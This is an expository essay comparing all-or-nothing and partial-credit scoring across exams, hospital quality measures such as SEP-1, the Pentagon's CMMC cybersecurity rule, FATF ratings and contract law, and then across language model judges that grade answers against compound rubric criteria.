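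Under plus/minus scoring, a candidate who thinks an option has probability *p* of being correct gains *p* and loses 1 − *p* on average by selecting it, so she should select it when *p* is above one half. When her score on the question is still zero, she cannot lose marks and should guess even at worse odds. Two candidates with equal knowledge can therefore get different scores because one is more willing to guess. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* objects more generally that penalties for wrong answers may measure a candidate's willingness to take risks and skill at taking tests.

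New scoring rules can have loopholes that their designers overlooked. *More "Oust The Incorrect"*, in *Rasch Measurement Transactions*, examines a proposal that candidates cross out every option they know to be wrong. They would earn a point for each one, but nothing if they crossed out the right answer. On a question with four options, a candidate who crosses out two at random has a 50% chance of keeping the right answer, and so averages one point out of a possible three. Crossing out one or three at random averages only 0.75. A candidate who knows nothing therefore does best by crossing out half the options. The calculation shows how test-wise candidates could exploit the rule, but it isn't evidence that any did.

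People can select too many options because they are unsure of the answer, rather than to collect points. In *INPRESS*, a survey of 303 people about monitoring blood pressure through a catheter, the average score on one question was 0.82 when the researchers counted only the correct options chosen, but 0.16 when they also penalized wrong choices. Many respondents had evidently ticked wrong options along with the right one. They had no license at stake, so uncertainty is a more likely reason than strategy. An exam board that saw the same pattern would have difficulty telling the two apart, but a penalty for wrong choices deals with both.

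The Göttingen exams provide some evidence about test-wiseness. Kanzow and colleagues looked for accidental cues, such as a correct statement that is longer than the others or a false one that contains the word "never". Half of the true-or-false sets had at least one. Students got 91% of the statements right in sets with cues and 84% in sets without them. The odds of scoring at least 0.6 on a set were 2.3 times as high with cues under all-or-nothing scoring, and 5.4 times as high under several of the partial-credit rules. This fits the idea that a cue helps more under partial credit, because a student can earn credit from it without knowing the rest of the set. But there were only 18 sets, so a few easy ones could account for much of the difference, and nobody observed whether students used the cues.

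The obvious way to exploit an OSCE checklist is to perform every step that might be on it, because extra questions can earn marks and don't lose any unless the list includes penalties. Time limits at each station and selective lists that give no marks for routine questions both curb this. The studies of checklists and global ratings compare scores across levels of training. An expert's low checklist score shows that the list undervalues efficiency, but not that students who score higher are deliberately reciting a list. Under a global rating, a student might instead try to impress the examiner with a confident manner, which would be harder to detect.

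Essay candidates can memorize a text in advance and reproduce it whatever the question is. The notes for Lumley's raters allowed them to penalize largely irrelevant answers that appeared to be memorized, and Rater 2 remarked that the text about deserving a house was not "one of those 'springtime in Koreas'". A hurdle for relevance defends well against memorized essays, because fluent English can't make up for ignoring the task. But it also severely penalizes a candidate who wrote an original text after misreading the instructions. The raters seem to have taken the problem of memorized answers seriously, though Lumley did not measure how common such answers were.

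Candidates may also be able to raise their marks by writing more. Rater 3 took marks off a short text even though the scale didn't mention length, so a candidate who padded the text might have done better with her. Padding could work more reliably with an automated essay scorer, a program that predicts the mark a human rater would give. If its developers train it on marks from raters who favor longer essays, it will tend to favor them too, for every candidate. A human rater who notices that the third paragraph repeats the first can decide to stop rewarding the extra words, but the program will discount them only if its training or design lets it recognize repetition.

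## How inspectors score hospitals and legal compliance

Inspectors who score hospitals or defense contractors rarely watch the work. They rely mostly on records that the organization under inspection wrote. They also need to combine results at two levels. They first decide whether each patient's care or each security control passes, then use those results to score the organization as a whole, and a scheme can be strict at one level and lenient at the other.

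### The case for all-or-none measurement

A care bundle is a short list of steps that every patient with a certain condition should receive. In health care, all-or-nothing scoring is called "all-or-none" scoring, and a hospital's score is the share of patients who received every step they were due. The main alternative, opportunity scoring, divides the total number of steps delivered to all patients by the total number due. Thomas Nolan and Donald Berwick argued for the stricter rule in *All-or-None Measurement Raises the Bar on Performance* (*JAMA*, 2006). They wrote that health care "should not be satisfied with partial credit or incomplete execution" (quoted in Shwartz, Restuccia and Rosen, *Composite Measures of Health Care Provider Performance*, 2015).

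Their argument starts from what patients want. A patient with five steps due wants all five, and a set of averages doesn't tell her how likely she is to get them. Suppose a hospital delivers each step to 90% of patients, and a miss on one step makes a miss on another no more likely. The share of patients who get everything is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or 59%. Four patients in ten miss something, although every step's own rate looks good. The all-or-none rate also depends on how the misses fall, which opportunity scoring can't show:

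| How the misses fall | Opportunity score | All-or-none score |
|---|---|---|
| One patient in ten misses all five steps | 90% | 90% |
| Misses are independent | 90% | 59% |
| No patient misses more than one step | 90% | 50% |

One objection to all-or-none scoring is that it ranks the first hospital in the table far above the third, even though a tenth of the first hospital's patients received no treatment at all. Most people would rather be a patient at the third hospital, unless a bundle with one step missing is nearly worthless.

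Nolan and Berwick's next premise is that some bundles bring little or no benefit unless every step is completed. If a surgical team sterilizes its instruments but not the patient's skin, the patient can still get an infection. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the US public insurance program for older people, advises designers of quality measures that all-or-none scoring is especially useful when partial completion brings no benefit. It cites a study of surgical patients in which a higher all-or-none score for infection prevention was associated with fewer infections, but scores for the individual steps were not significantly associated with fewer infections. That result fits the premise, but it would also appear if well-run hospitals both completed their checklists and prevented infections in other ways. Many bundles also combine steps that work separately.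 For example, aspirin helps a patient after a heart attack whether or not a nurse has advised him to stop smoking.

Another argument for all-or-none scoring is that it makes hospitals look at the whole system of care. Five steps may involve an ambulance crew, a laboratory and two shifts of nurses, and each group can report a good rate for its own step while some patients don't receive all five. The score shows that steps were missed but not which ones, so a hospital still needs the individual rates to fix the problem, as Shwartz and colleagues point out.

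The last premise is that the all-or-none score is more sensitive to improvement. It does change more, but it is also noisier. If the hospital in the example raises its completion rate for every step from 90% to 95%, its opportunity score rises by 5 points and its all-or-none score by 18, from 59% to 77%. In a sample of 100 patients, the standard error is about 1.3 points for the opportunity score and 4.9 for the all-or-none score. Both improvements are therefore about 3.7 standard errors, so the larger change is easier to see on a chart but no easier to distinguish from chance.

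Errors in the records add up too. If a reviewer wrongly marks 2% of completed steps as missing, a hospital with perfect care gets an opportunity score of 98% but an all-or-none score of about 90%. CMS warns that one unreliable component can make the whole score unreliable.

Another objection is that the rule treats every step as equally important. Barclay, Dixon-Woods and Lyratzopoulos (2018), in *The problem with composite indicators*, give the example of a "textbook outcome" after colon cancer surgery. A patient scores 1 if everything goes well and 0 if anything goes wrong, so a few extra days in hospital count the same as death. They suggest ranking the outcomes by harm or by patients' preferences. Milder versions of the rule can apply all-or-none scoring only to a core of steps with the best evidence, or count a patient as a success if she received at least five of six steps.

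### What the choice does to rankings

The choice between two scoring rules matters little for a league table if both always rank hospitals in the same order. *Comparison of composite measure methodologies for rewarding quality of care* (Eapen et al., 2011) compared opportunity scoring with all-or-none scoring, using the records of 194,245 heart attack patients from 334 US hospitals. The median hospital scored 95.5 under opportunity scoring and 88.9 under all-or-none scoring. The middle half of hospitals ranged from 90.4 to 98.0 under the first and from 79.7 to 94.4 under the second, a range about twice as wide. But the two rankings correlated at 0.93, and the top and bottom fifths contained mostly the same hospitals.

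The two rules did about equally well at identifying hospitals where fewer patients died. Opportunity scores had a correlation of −0.25 with the 30-day death rate, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and all-or-none scores had a correlation of −0.24. Neither score correlated with readmissions. If missing one step of heart attack care undid the benefit of the others, the all-or-none score should have had some advantage.

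The misses were probably clustered. If every patient had been due all six steps and misses were independent, an average of 95.5% per step would give an all-or-none rate of about 76%, but the observed rate was 88.9%. Part of the difference must come from patients who were eligible for fewer than six steps, and the rest from patients who missed several at once. When misses cluster this heavily, the two rules produce more similar results.

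The scoring methods' results differed more in British family practices. *Combining Multiple Indicators of Clinical Quality* (Reeves, Campbell and colleagues, 2007) compared five methods, which are easiest to follow with an invented practice of three patients. Ann and Ben each need steps A to E, and Cara needs only A and B. Ann gets all five steps, while Ben and Cara each miss step B.

| Method | What it averages | Score |
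|---|---|---|
| All-or-none | Patients who got every step due | 33% |
| 70% standard | Patients who got at least 70% of the steps due | 67% |
| Overall percentage (opportunity scoring) | All steps delivered, out of all steps due | 83% |
| Indicator average | The delivery rate of each step | 87% |
| Patient average | The share of due steps that each patient got | 77% |

Reeves and colleagues applied these methods to two sets of audits. The first covered 1,178 patients with 23 different conditions in 16 practices, and 6 of the 16 moved between the top and bottom quarters of the ranking depending on the method. According to Shwartz and colleagues, even switching between two lenient methods, the indicator average and the patient average, moved 56% of practices by more than a quarter of the ranking. The second set covered 3,285 patients with three common conditions in 60 practices. Many of the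 methods correlated above 0.90 in this set, but all-or-none scoring correlated with the others at only about 0.80.

The number and variety of the measures probably explain much of the contrast with the heart attack study. Six related steps for one illness tend to go right or wrong together, but a practice can treat diabetes well and back pain poorly. Small samples must have contributed too, since the first audit averaged only 74 patients per practice. A high correlation is less reassuring when payment depends on a cutoff. Shwartz and colleagues describe another comparison, between opportunity scoring and a statistical model of quality, in which the rankings correlated at 0.92. Even so, about a fifth of the hospitals in the top tenth under one method were not in the top tenth under the other.

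### SEP-1, a strict rule for a varied illness

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill within hours. Since 2015, CMS has required hospitals to report how often they complete SEP-1, its bundle of required steps for sepsis care. The measure covers patients with severe sepsis, which means a suspected infection, signs of inflammation and a failing organ. More steps are required if blood pressure stays low or if the blood contains a lot of lactate, a sign that tissues are short of oxygen. The table is based on the summary in *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes* (Rhee, Train and colleagues, 2025).

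| Step | Required for | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Measure lactate | Everyone | 3 hours |
| Take blood cultures | Everyone | 3 hours |
| Give antibiotics | Everyone | 3 hours |
| Give 30 mL of fluid per kg of body weight | Low blood pressure, or lactate of 4.0 mmol/L or more | 3 hours |
| Measure lactate again | First lactate above 2.0 mmol/L | 6 hours |
| Give drugs to raise blood pressure | Shock with persistently low pressure | 6 hours |
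| Record a second examination of fluid status or circulation | Septic shock | 6 hours |

A hospital gets credit for a patient only if it completes and documents every step that applies. Staff review up to 20 cases a month and may stop reading a record at the first failure. This saves work, but the official data can't show whether the hospital missed one step or five for a patient.

The conditional steps make the rule harsher for sicker patients. A hospital that completes each step 90% of the time, independently, passes for 73% of patients who need three steps and 48% of those who need all seven. Opportunity scoring would give it 90% for both groups. Since patients in shock are more likely to die, a simple comparison will show more deaths among patients whose bundles were incomplete, even if completing the bundle has no effect on survival.

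Rhee and colleagues examined this problem in the records of 590 emergency patients at four teaching hospitals. Care met SEP-1 for 57% of them. Of the failures, 31% were for fluids, 20% for a missing repeat lactate test and 16% for late antibiotics, which are all scored the same. In the hospital, 11.9% of patients with compliant care died, compared with 16.1% of the others. This simple comparison is unreliable, because the apparent benefit of compliance shrank as the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The odds ratio for death with compliant care was 0.60 at first. It rose to 0.71 after they adjusted for age and other illnesses, to 0.86 after they adjusted for severity, and to 1.08 after they also accounted for complications such as confusion, the need for an urgent procedure or a second acute illness. The final estimate has a confidence interval of 0.61 to 1.91, so it can't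 rule out a real benefit or a real harm.

A larger study, *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management Bundle Performance Measure and Outcomes* (2021), covered 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis at 114 hospitals, from two years before SEP-1 began to two years after. Lactate testing jumped as soon as the measure began. Broad-spectrum antibiotic use was already rising and continued to rise at the same rate, although critics had feared that a three-hour deadline would push doctors to give antibiotics to patients who didn't need them. The combined rate of death and discharge to hospice did not improve.

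*The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, 2025) reviewed 17 studies, all observational and none with a low risk of bias. It found no moderate- or high-level evidence linking compliance or the measure's introduction to mortality, and it urged CMS to reconsider tying SEP-1 to payment. This lack of strong evidence doesn't mean that prompt antibiotics are useless in septic shock, because a bundle can contain a lifesaving step and still be a poor measure when the other steps determine who passes.

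CMS went ahead with tying payment to SEP-1. As Chanu Rhee explained in Healio's *Q&A* (2023), hospitals at first only had to report their results, which have been public since 2018. From fiscal year 2026, SEP-1 also counts in the Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program, which withholds 2% of hospitals' base payments and redistributes the money according to their scores. The Quality Reporting Center's *FY2026 Hospital VBP Quick Reference Guide* (2025) lists a threshold of 59.7% and a benchmark of 84.4% for the first year. Its *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Hospital Value-Based Purchasing (VBP) Program Quick Reference Guide* (2024) lists 61.8% and 86.1% for payments from October 2026 to September 2027.

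A hospital earns achievement points on a sliding scale between the two figures. One that completed the bundle for 74% of its patients in 2025 would earn about five points out of ten. A hospital can therefore earn substantial partial credit under SEP-1, even though it gets none for a patient who received only part of the bundle. SEP-1 is one of six measures in a safety category that makes up a quarter of the total score, so for a hospital with data on all six, it accounts for only about 4% of that score.

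The dispute over SEP-1 continued through 2025 and 2026. In 2023, the American Hospital Association had told CMS that basing payment on a "well-intentioned but flawed" bundle could have too many unintended consequences, as the journalist Dorothy Brooks reported. Sepsis Alliance, a patient advocacy group, wants CMS to keep SEP-1 alongside newer outcome measures because no other national measure checks whether patients receive timely care. In May 2026, the Quality Reporting Center's *SEP-1 Webinar* (2026) announced training on version 5.18a of the specifications. According to CMS's fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), the payment rule of July 31, 2026 did not list SEP-1 among the measures it removed, and it added a measure of readmissions after sepsis that will affect payments from fiscal year 2030. CMS also asked for comments on a risk-adjusted measure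 of sepsis deaths, as IHA's *Medicare IPPS Final Rule* (2026) notes. An outcome measure would avoid the question of how to score an incomplete bundle, but it would depend heavily on how well CMS adjusted for how ill patients were.

### The Pentagon's cybersecurity rule

Compliance audits often score each requirement as all-or-nothing but apply a more flexible rule to the total. One example is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). The US Department of Defense set it out in part 170 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations and began adding it to contracts in November 2025. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information generally need Level 2, which has 110 security requirements. Assessors check these against 320 smaller statements called assessment objectives.

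One requirement for controlling access to a company's systems has six objectives. Three are to identify the authorized users, the programs that act for them and the authorized devices. The other three are to limit access to those users, programs and devices. The assessor judges each objective separately and doesn't accept draft policies as evidence. Under section 170.24, the requirement is met only if every applicable objective is satisfied.

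The exceptions are narrow. Assessors disregard an objective or requirement that doesn't apply, such as one about public websites for a company that has none. If full compliance isn't feasible, as with some test equipment or medical devices, the company can describe an "enduring exception" and its safeguards in its security plan, and the assessor marks the requirement as met. The assessor can also mark a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency", such as a fault that a software patch introduced, if the company is tracking and correcting it. The deficiency must arise after the company has put the control in place, so a half-finished installation doesn't qualify. The department's chief information officer can also accept an alternative measure as equally effective.

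A company starts with 110 points and loses five, three or one for each requirement it fails, depending on how much damage the gap could allow. The score can fall as low as −203. The rule gives partial credit for two requirements. A company that uses multifactor authentication for remote and privileged users but not for everyone else loses three points instead of five. A company that encrypts its data with software that lacks federal validation also loses three instead of five. The partial credit evidently reflects a judgment that these two half measures prevent much of the harm.

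A company with a few gaps can get conditional status if it scores at least 88 points, and it then has 180 days to close them. Each gap must be in a one-point requirement, with an exception for unvalidated encryption. A few one-point requirements can't be left open. The table shows how these conditions apply to companies that meet every other requirement.

| What the company fails | Score | Result |
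|---|---|---|
| 22 permitted one-point requirements | 88 | Conditional status |
| 23 permitted one-point requirements | 87 | No status |
| The access requirement, with five of six objectives satisfied | 105 | No status |
| Keeping logs of physical access | 109 | No status |

The two best scores in this table fail, while a score of 88 passes. The rule is meant to decide which gaps the government will tolerate for six months, so this is odd only if the score is read as a measure of security. Poor visitor logs are probably less dangerous than 22 other gaps combined, but they are cheap to fix, which is a reason to refuse any delay.

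### Graded ratings and substantial performance

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, uses graded ratings instead. For each of its 40 Recommendations, it rates a country's laws and institutions as compliant if they have no shortcomings, largely compliant if the shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate, and non-compliant if they are major. Under its methodology, assessors weigh the criteria by their importance in that country. For example, a missing rule for casinos matters little in a country with no large casinos. Because the criteria differ in weight, a country can meet most of them and still have a major shortcoming.

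These ratings preserve information that a pass or fail would discard, but they depend on the assessor's idea of "minor" and "moderate". They are also later converted into a pass or fail, with the cutoff at a different point on the scale. In the FATF's fourth round of evaluations, a country came under closer monitoring if it was rated partially compliant or non-compliant on eight or more recommendations, or on any one of five core recommendations. A government near the limit therefore had a strong reason to argue over whether a rating should be "largely compliant" or "partially compliant", but little reason to turn a "largely compliant" into a "compliant".

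The FATF separately rates how well a country's system works in practice, on 11 outcomes such as whether it prosecutes money launderers. A legislature can pass a good law that no one enforces, so a score based only on the laws can miss serious failures. In a 2022 review, the FATF reported that countries' compliance with its technical standards had risen from 36% in 2012 to 76%, but that effectiveness lagged well behind.

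Courts have a much longer history of deciding what an almost complete performance is worth. In *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent*, decided by New York's highest court in 1921, a builder had put up a country house for about $77,000. The contract called for wrought-iron pipe made in Reading, Pennsylvania. After moving in, the owner learned that much of the pipe came from other factories and refused to pay the last $3,483.46. The builder offered to show that the other pipe was just as good and that replacing it would mean tearing down finished walls.

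The court ruled for the builder by four votes to three. Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion distinguished between terms whose breach releases the other party from paying and terms whose breach requires only compensation. A court should decide which kind a term is by considering its purpose, the reason for the deviation and how cruel it would be to insist on strict performance. Compensation here meant the difference in the house's value, which was close to nothing, rather than the cost of replacing the pipe. Under this doctrine of substantial performance, a contractor who has done nearly everything can collect the price minus the value of what is missing.

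Two limits on the doctrine are useful for designing scoring rules. First, the doctrine protects only innocent deviations, so a builder who substitutes cheaper pipe on purpose can't rely on it. Second, the parties can opt out by stating plainly that the owner need not pay unless the work meets the term exactly. The first limit removes much of the incentive to exploit the leniency, but it requires a judge to find out why the builder deviated, which a grader who sees only the finished work usually can't do.

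The dissenting judge, Chester McLaughlin, thought the owner was entitled to the pipe he had ordered, whatever his reasons. Less than half of the pipe was from Reading, and McLaughlin regarded the failure as either intentional or grossly negligent. His argument is strongest when the person who sets a requirement knows something the grader doesn't. For example, a security engineer may require a specific type of encryption because of a weakness the auditor has never heard of, so it would be risky to let the auditor decide whether another type is just as good.

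### False scores, missing patients and empty paperwork

The best-documented way that defense contractors exploit scoring is by overstating their scores. MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, agreed in March 2025 to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from those who knowingly make false claims for payment. According to the Department of Justice, the company reported a cybersecurity score of 104 in January 2021, on the scale from −203 to 110 that CMMC later adopted. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, which implies 252 points of deductions rather than the 6 implied by the reported score. MORSECORP did not correct the score until June 2023, three months after receiving a government subpoena.

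The contract rules of the time required companies to post a score but set no minimum, so MORSECORP did not need 104 points to qualify, though a high score presumably looked better to buyers. The case is weak evidence about all-or-nothing scoring, because a company willing to leave a false score in place can do so under any scoring rule. Independent checks address false scores more directly. CMMC adds outside assessors for many contracts and requires a senior official to affirm compliance every year.

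Georgia Tech's research corporation settled a similar case for $875,000 in September 2025, with no determination of liability. The government alleged that the corporation's score of 98 was for a "fictitious" computing environment and did not apply to any system that would handle defense information. If that is true, every answer on the form could have been accurate for that environment.

A hospital or clinic can raise a percentage more subtly by removing cases from the denominator. A British pay scheme that began in 2004 let family doctors exclude patients who refused a treatment or for whom it was unsuitable. Tim Doran and colleagues found in 2006 that the typical English practice excluded about 6% of patients, but around 1% excluded more than 15%. Hugh Gravelle, Matt Sutton and Ada Ma later found that Scottish practices which fell short of the top payment threshold in the first year raised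 their exclusions in the second, a pattern consistent with gaming. The scheme paid for each indicator separately, so this happened even with partial credit.

Organizations can also leave out whole measures. Shwartz and colleagues describe a US program on hospital infections that gave the worst score to hospitals that reported neither of two infection rates. A hospital that reported only one was scored on that one alone, so it had a reason to submit its better rate and withhold the other. Barclay and colleagues found that hospitals that reported on more areas did systematically worse in CMS's star ratings. They add that this may reflect real differences or unfair comparisons between kinds of hospital, and nobody has shown that the hospitals withheld data on purpose. It is reasonable to drop a part that doesn't apply, but whoever is being inspected shouldn't decide which parts apply.

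Records can also show steps that never took place. In *Implementing a Surgical Checklist* (2012), Shauna Levy and colleagues sent observers to 142 children's operations at a hospital whose own data showed 100% completion of the checklist before the first incision. The observed teams never carried out all 13 items, and they averaged four. The hospital's score depended much more on the data source than on the scoring rule. Its records gave 100% under any rule, while the observations gave 0% under all-or-none scoring and about 31% under opportunity scoring.

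Better paperwork can be innocent, though. Nassem (2025), in *Improving CMS SEP-1 Sepsis Bundle Compliance With Additional Documentation Measures*, describes a community hospital that met SEP-1 for 57% of patients and wanted to reach 69%. It introduced a template for doctors' notes and a standard set of orders, then education sheets, and finally a compulsory paper form. An order set can remind a doctor to order blood cultures, which helps the patient, but a template can also supply the sentence about a second examination, which satisfies the measure even if the examination was poor. A rise in compliance alone wouldn't show which had happened.

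### Why effort moves to what is measured

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave the standard economic explanation in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). A worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure some of them better than others. In one example, a teacher's pay depends on test scores. The tests cover basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so the teacher spends more time on those skills and less on the rest. A larger bonus makes this worse, even if the tests measure the basic skills perfectly.

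In the simplest version of their model there are two tasks, and the employer can measure only the first. The best bonus per unit of measured performance is

*α* = (*B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub>*C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub>) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*<sub>11</sub> − *C*<sub>12</sub>²/*C*<sub>22</sub>)).

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are the values of a little more effort on each task. *C*<sub>11</sub> and *C*<sub>22</sub> are how quickly each task becomes more tiring, and *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much working on one task makes the other harder. *r* is the worker's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the noise in the measurement. Suppose *B*<sub>1</sub>, *B*<sub>2</sub>, *C*<sub>11</sub>, *C*<sub>22</sub> and *rσ*² all equal 1. If working on one task doesn't make the other harder, *C*<sub>12</sub> is zero and the best bonus is 0.50. If *C*<sub>12</sub> is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.29. If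 the unmeasured task is also twice as valuable, the best bonus is zero, and the employer does better with a fixed salary.

SEP-1 fits this account fairly well. Lactate tests are easy to order and leave a clear record, and lactate testing rose when the measure began. Recognizing sepsis in a confused patient without a fever takes skill, and the measure doesn't directly reward it. The data can't show that hospitals shifted effort from diagnosis to testing, so the model is only a plausible explanation.

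The combination rule affects which measured parts of care get more effort. Under opportunity scoring, a hospital gains most by working on the easiest steps. Under all-or-none scoring, a nurse with time for one task can raise the score by completing a bundle that lacks only a repeat lactate test, but not by helping a patient whose antibiotics were already late, even though that patient may be in more danger. Nurses presumably help that patient anyway, out of duty and concern.

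A badly chosen average can even penalize an improvement. Shwartz and colleagues give an example with three kinds of harmful event, each weighted by its share of all events. A hospital with 20, 40 and 20 events among 100, 60 and 40 patients at risk has a harm score of 0.508. If it prevents ten events of the first kind, its score worsens to 0.538 because weight shifts to the kinds with higher rates. Under opportunity scoring, preventing any ten events lowers the score from 0.40 to 0.35.

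None of these cases isolates the effect of the scoring rule on behavior. The comparisons of heart attack care and family practices applied different rules to care that doctors had already given, so they show how the rules change rankings but not how doctors would respond. SEP-1 has been all-or-nothing from the start, and CMS has not scored any group of hospitals on the same steps with partial credit. Its introduction also brought new reporting duties, followed by publicity and payment. In the False Claims Act cases, the problem was the companies' statements, and in the British scheme it was the power to exclude patients. Shwartz and colleagues wrote in 2015 that there was much to learn about how different composite measures affect behavior. A direct test would randomly assign hospitals to all-or-none or opportunity scoring of the same bundle, with equal money at stake, and use outside observers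 to check both the recorded steps and the care that neither score covers.

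## How language model judges decide a compound criterion

A language model judge reads the work itself, along with a prompt that explains in ordinary English how to treat a partly met criterion. The score depends on whether the model follows that explanation, and the evidence on whether models do so conflicts. In one study, judges were much stricter than people, while in another, a judge gave high ratings to answers with obvious omissions.

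### What the judge sees and returns

*RuACT* (2026), which describes a way of training language models on rubrics, contains a typical grading prompt. The judge receives the user's question, one final answer and a numbered list of criteria. It does not receive the criteria's weights, a reference answer, other answers to the question or the hidden reasoning that came before the answer. It marks each criterion "present" or "not present", and a program then applies the weights.

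The instructions follow the HealthBench rule that one missing part fails the whole criterion, so the judge should reject the ibuprofen reply that omits the bleeding risk. The rule has an exception for lists of examples introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including".

The word "including" makes this exception wider than a rubric writer may expect. Suppose a doctor writes that a reply should "explain what to do next, including when to call an ambulance". The doctor probably means to require the advice about the ambulance, but a judge could treat it as one example of a next step and pass a reply that omits it. Writing "and say when to call an ambulance" instead avoids the problem.

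Prompts also differ on whether unlisted examples count. In *RuACT*, one valid listed example can be enough, so a judge that takes "listed" literally might reject a reply that mentions only cramps when the criterion lists nausea and vomiting. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt that accepts other examples if they are valid and reasonable.

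Some rubrics also have negative criteria, which describe a fault and take points off. In *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of legal tasks, the judge returns "true" when an answer matches the description of the fault, and the answer then loses points. The all-parts instruction makes points harder to earn, but when it is applied to negative criteria scored this way, it also lets partly faulty answers avoid a penalty. Suppose a negative criterion reads "calls the ibuprofen safe and doesn't suggest phoning a doctor". A reply that wrongly calls the drug safe but suggests phoning a doctor matches only half of the description, so it loses no points.

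Other designs change how much the judge considers at once. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a software framework that makes a separate call for each criterion. The judge returns "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a one- or two-sentence reason that cites evidence. Separate calls reduce the risk that an answer's strength on one criterion will influence the verdict on another, but they don't separate the parts within a criterion. The judge in *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) instead reads the whole rubric and returns a single rating from 1 to 5, with no reasons.

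### An instruction instead of a calculation

When a program combines the verdicts, all-or-nothing scoring is certain to be strict. Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026), in *SWE Atlas*, test AI coding agents, partly by asking them questions about existing software. An answer passes only if the judge says yes to every required item in its rubric. One question asks why an email service sometimes sends a reply to the wrong user. A complete answer needs three observations:

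- two contacts can share one reply address, and the software picks either of them;
- over several test messages, replies to that address reach different users;
- a reply that matches no contact bounces in a particular way.

GPT-5.4 ran the software and demonstrated the first two, but never tried a message with no matching contact, so its answer failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 0.67 of the rubric and Gemini 3.1 Pro met 0.33, and both also failed.

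No program enforces the rule inside a single compound criterion. The model produces one verdict for all three conditions, and it may overlook the missing one or give it little weight. Mahmoud and colleagues found many cases of false credit for partly met compound criteria. Shen and colleagues and *Rubricon* (2026) both advise rubric writers to split most such criteria. A written explanation helps a person find mistakes, but Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model may produce it after the fact, so it doesn't prove that the model checked each part.

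People don't always follow strict instructions either. Goel and colleagues trained a language model to write research plans and recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with those of the original model. For each of 100 research goals, three experts graded both plans on ten rubric items. A plan met an item only if the relevant part passed seven checks. It had to address the requirement, give specific details, justify its approach, have no overlooked flaws, avoid unnecessary cost, raise no ethical concerns and agree with the rest of the plan. Every item was therefore a compound requirement, whatever its wording.

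The guidelines required the experts to reject an item if it failed even one check. In practice, the experts generally accepted an item if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. They marked 73.8% of items as met for the original model and 79.8% for the trained one.

A prompt can make a judge stricter in several ways. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a project on scoring students' answers in German, tells the judge to return "false" when in doubt and to choose the lower of two levels unless the answer clearly reaches the higher one. Goel and colleagues found that models small enough to run on their own computers were often too lenient when they graded items directly. They had the judge first list the plan's weaknesses, then list which of the seven checks each item failed. An item counted as met only if the second list was empty, so the judge could no longer note a failed check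 and pass the item anyway. This made the judge stricter and brought its verdicts closer to those of a larger model, Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Two grades or three

A middle grade lets a judge record that a criterion is partly met. In *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well language model judges and people agree when they use one. They wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 research questions and collected 303 reports from three AI research agents. Nine people and three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) graded the reports, marking each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0).

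The study measures agreement with macro F1. For each grade, F1 is

Agreement on a grade equals 2 × (number of items that both the person and the judge gave that grade) / (number of items the person gave it + number of items the judge gave it).

Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each grade, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, gives the formula for two grades. Sharma and colleagues found agreement of 0.53 to 0.57 with three grades and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, and they conclude that partial credit "introduces ambiguity without improving discriminative power".

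The figures don't support this conclusion as well as they seem to. A judge that guesses at random among equally common grades averages 0.50 with two grades and only 0.33 with three, so some drop is built into the measure. The two-grade figures also don't come from asking a simpler question. Sharma and colleagues took the three-grade verdicts and counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", which removes every disagreement between those two grades. An invented set of 100 verdicts shows how much this can matter:

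| Person's grade | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partially | Judge: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied (50) | 37 | 5 | 8 |
| Partially satisfied (20) | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Not satisfied (30) | 7 | 6 | 17 |

On the same set of verdicts, the judge's macro F1 is 0.53 with three grades, 0.74 if "partially satisfied" counts as "not satisfied", and 0.66 if it counts as "satisfied".

There is little evidence for or against the claim about discriminative power. The three agents scored 0.677, 0.664 and 0.566 with partial credit and 0.615, 0.597 and 0.487 without it, so their order didn't change. Three agents are too few to show whether partial credit helps to separate good reports from bad ones. A better test would be to grade the reports again with a yes-or-no prompt and check which set of scores is closer to experts' overall rankings.

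The middle grade in this study was probably ambiguous, and its wording is a likely cause. The prompt defines "not satisfied" as "key elements are missing, incorrect, or inadequately addressed". It defines "partially satisfied" as having some elements that are "incomplete, lacking depth, or missing important aspects". The ibuprofen reply that omits the bleeding risk fits both definitions, as does a reply that covers all three parts vaguely.

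A partial grade can have an exact definition. In an example from *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark for scoring short answers, a student earns the partial grade for describing "X or Y" and the full grade for describing "X and Y". Two graders who agree on which of X and Y the answer describes must agree on the grade. Graders can still disagree about whether a vague description of X is enough.

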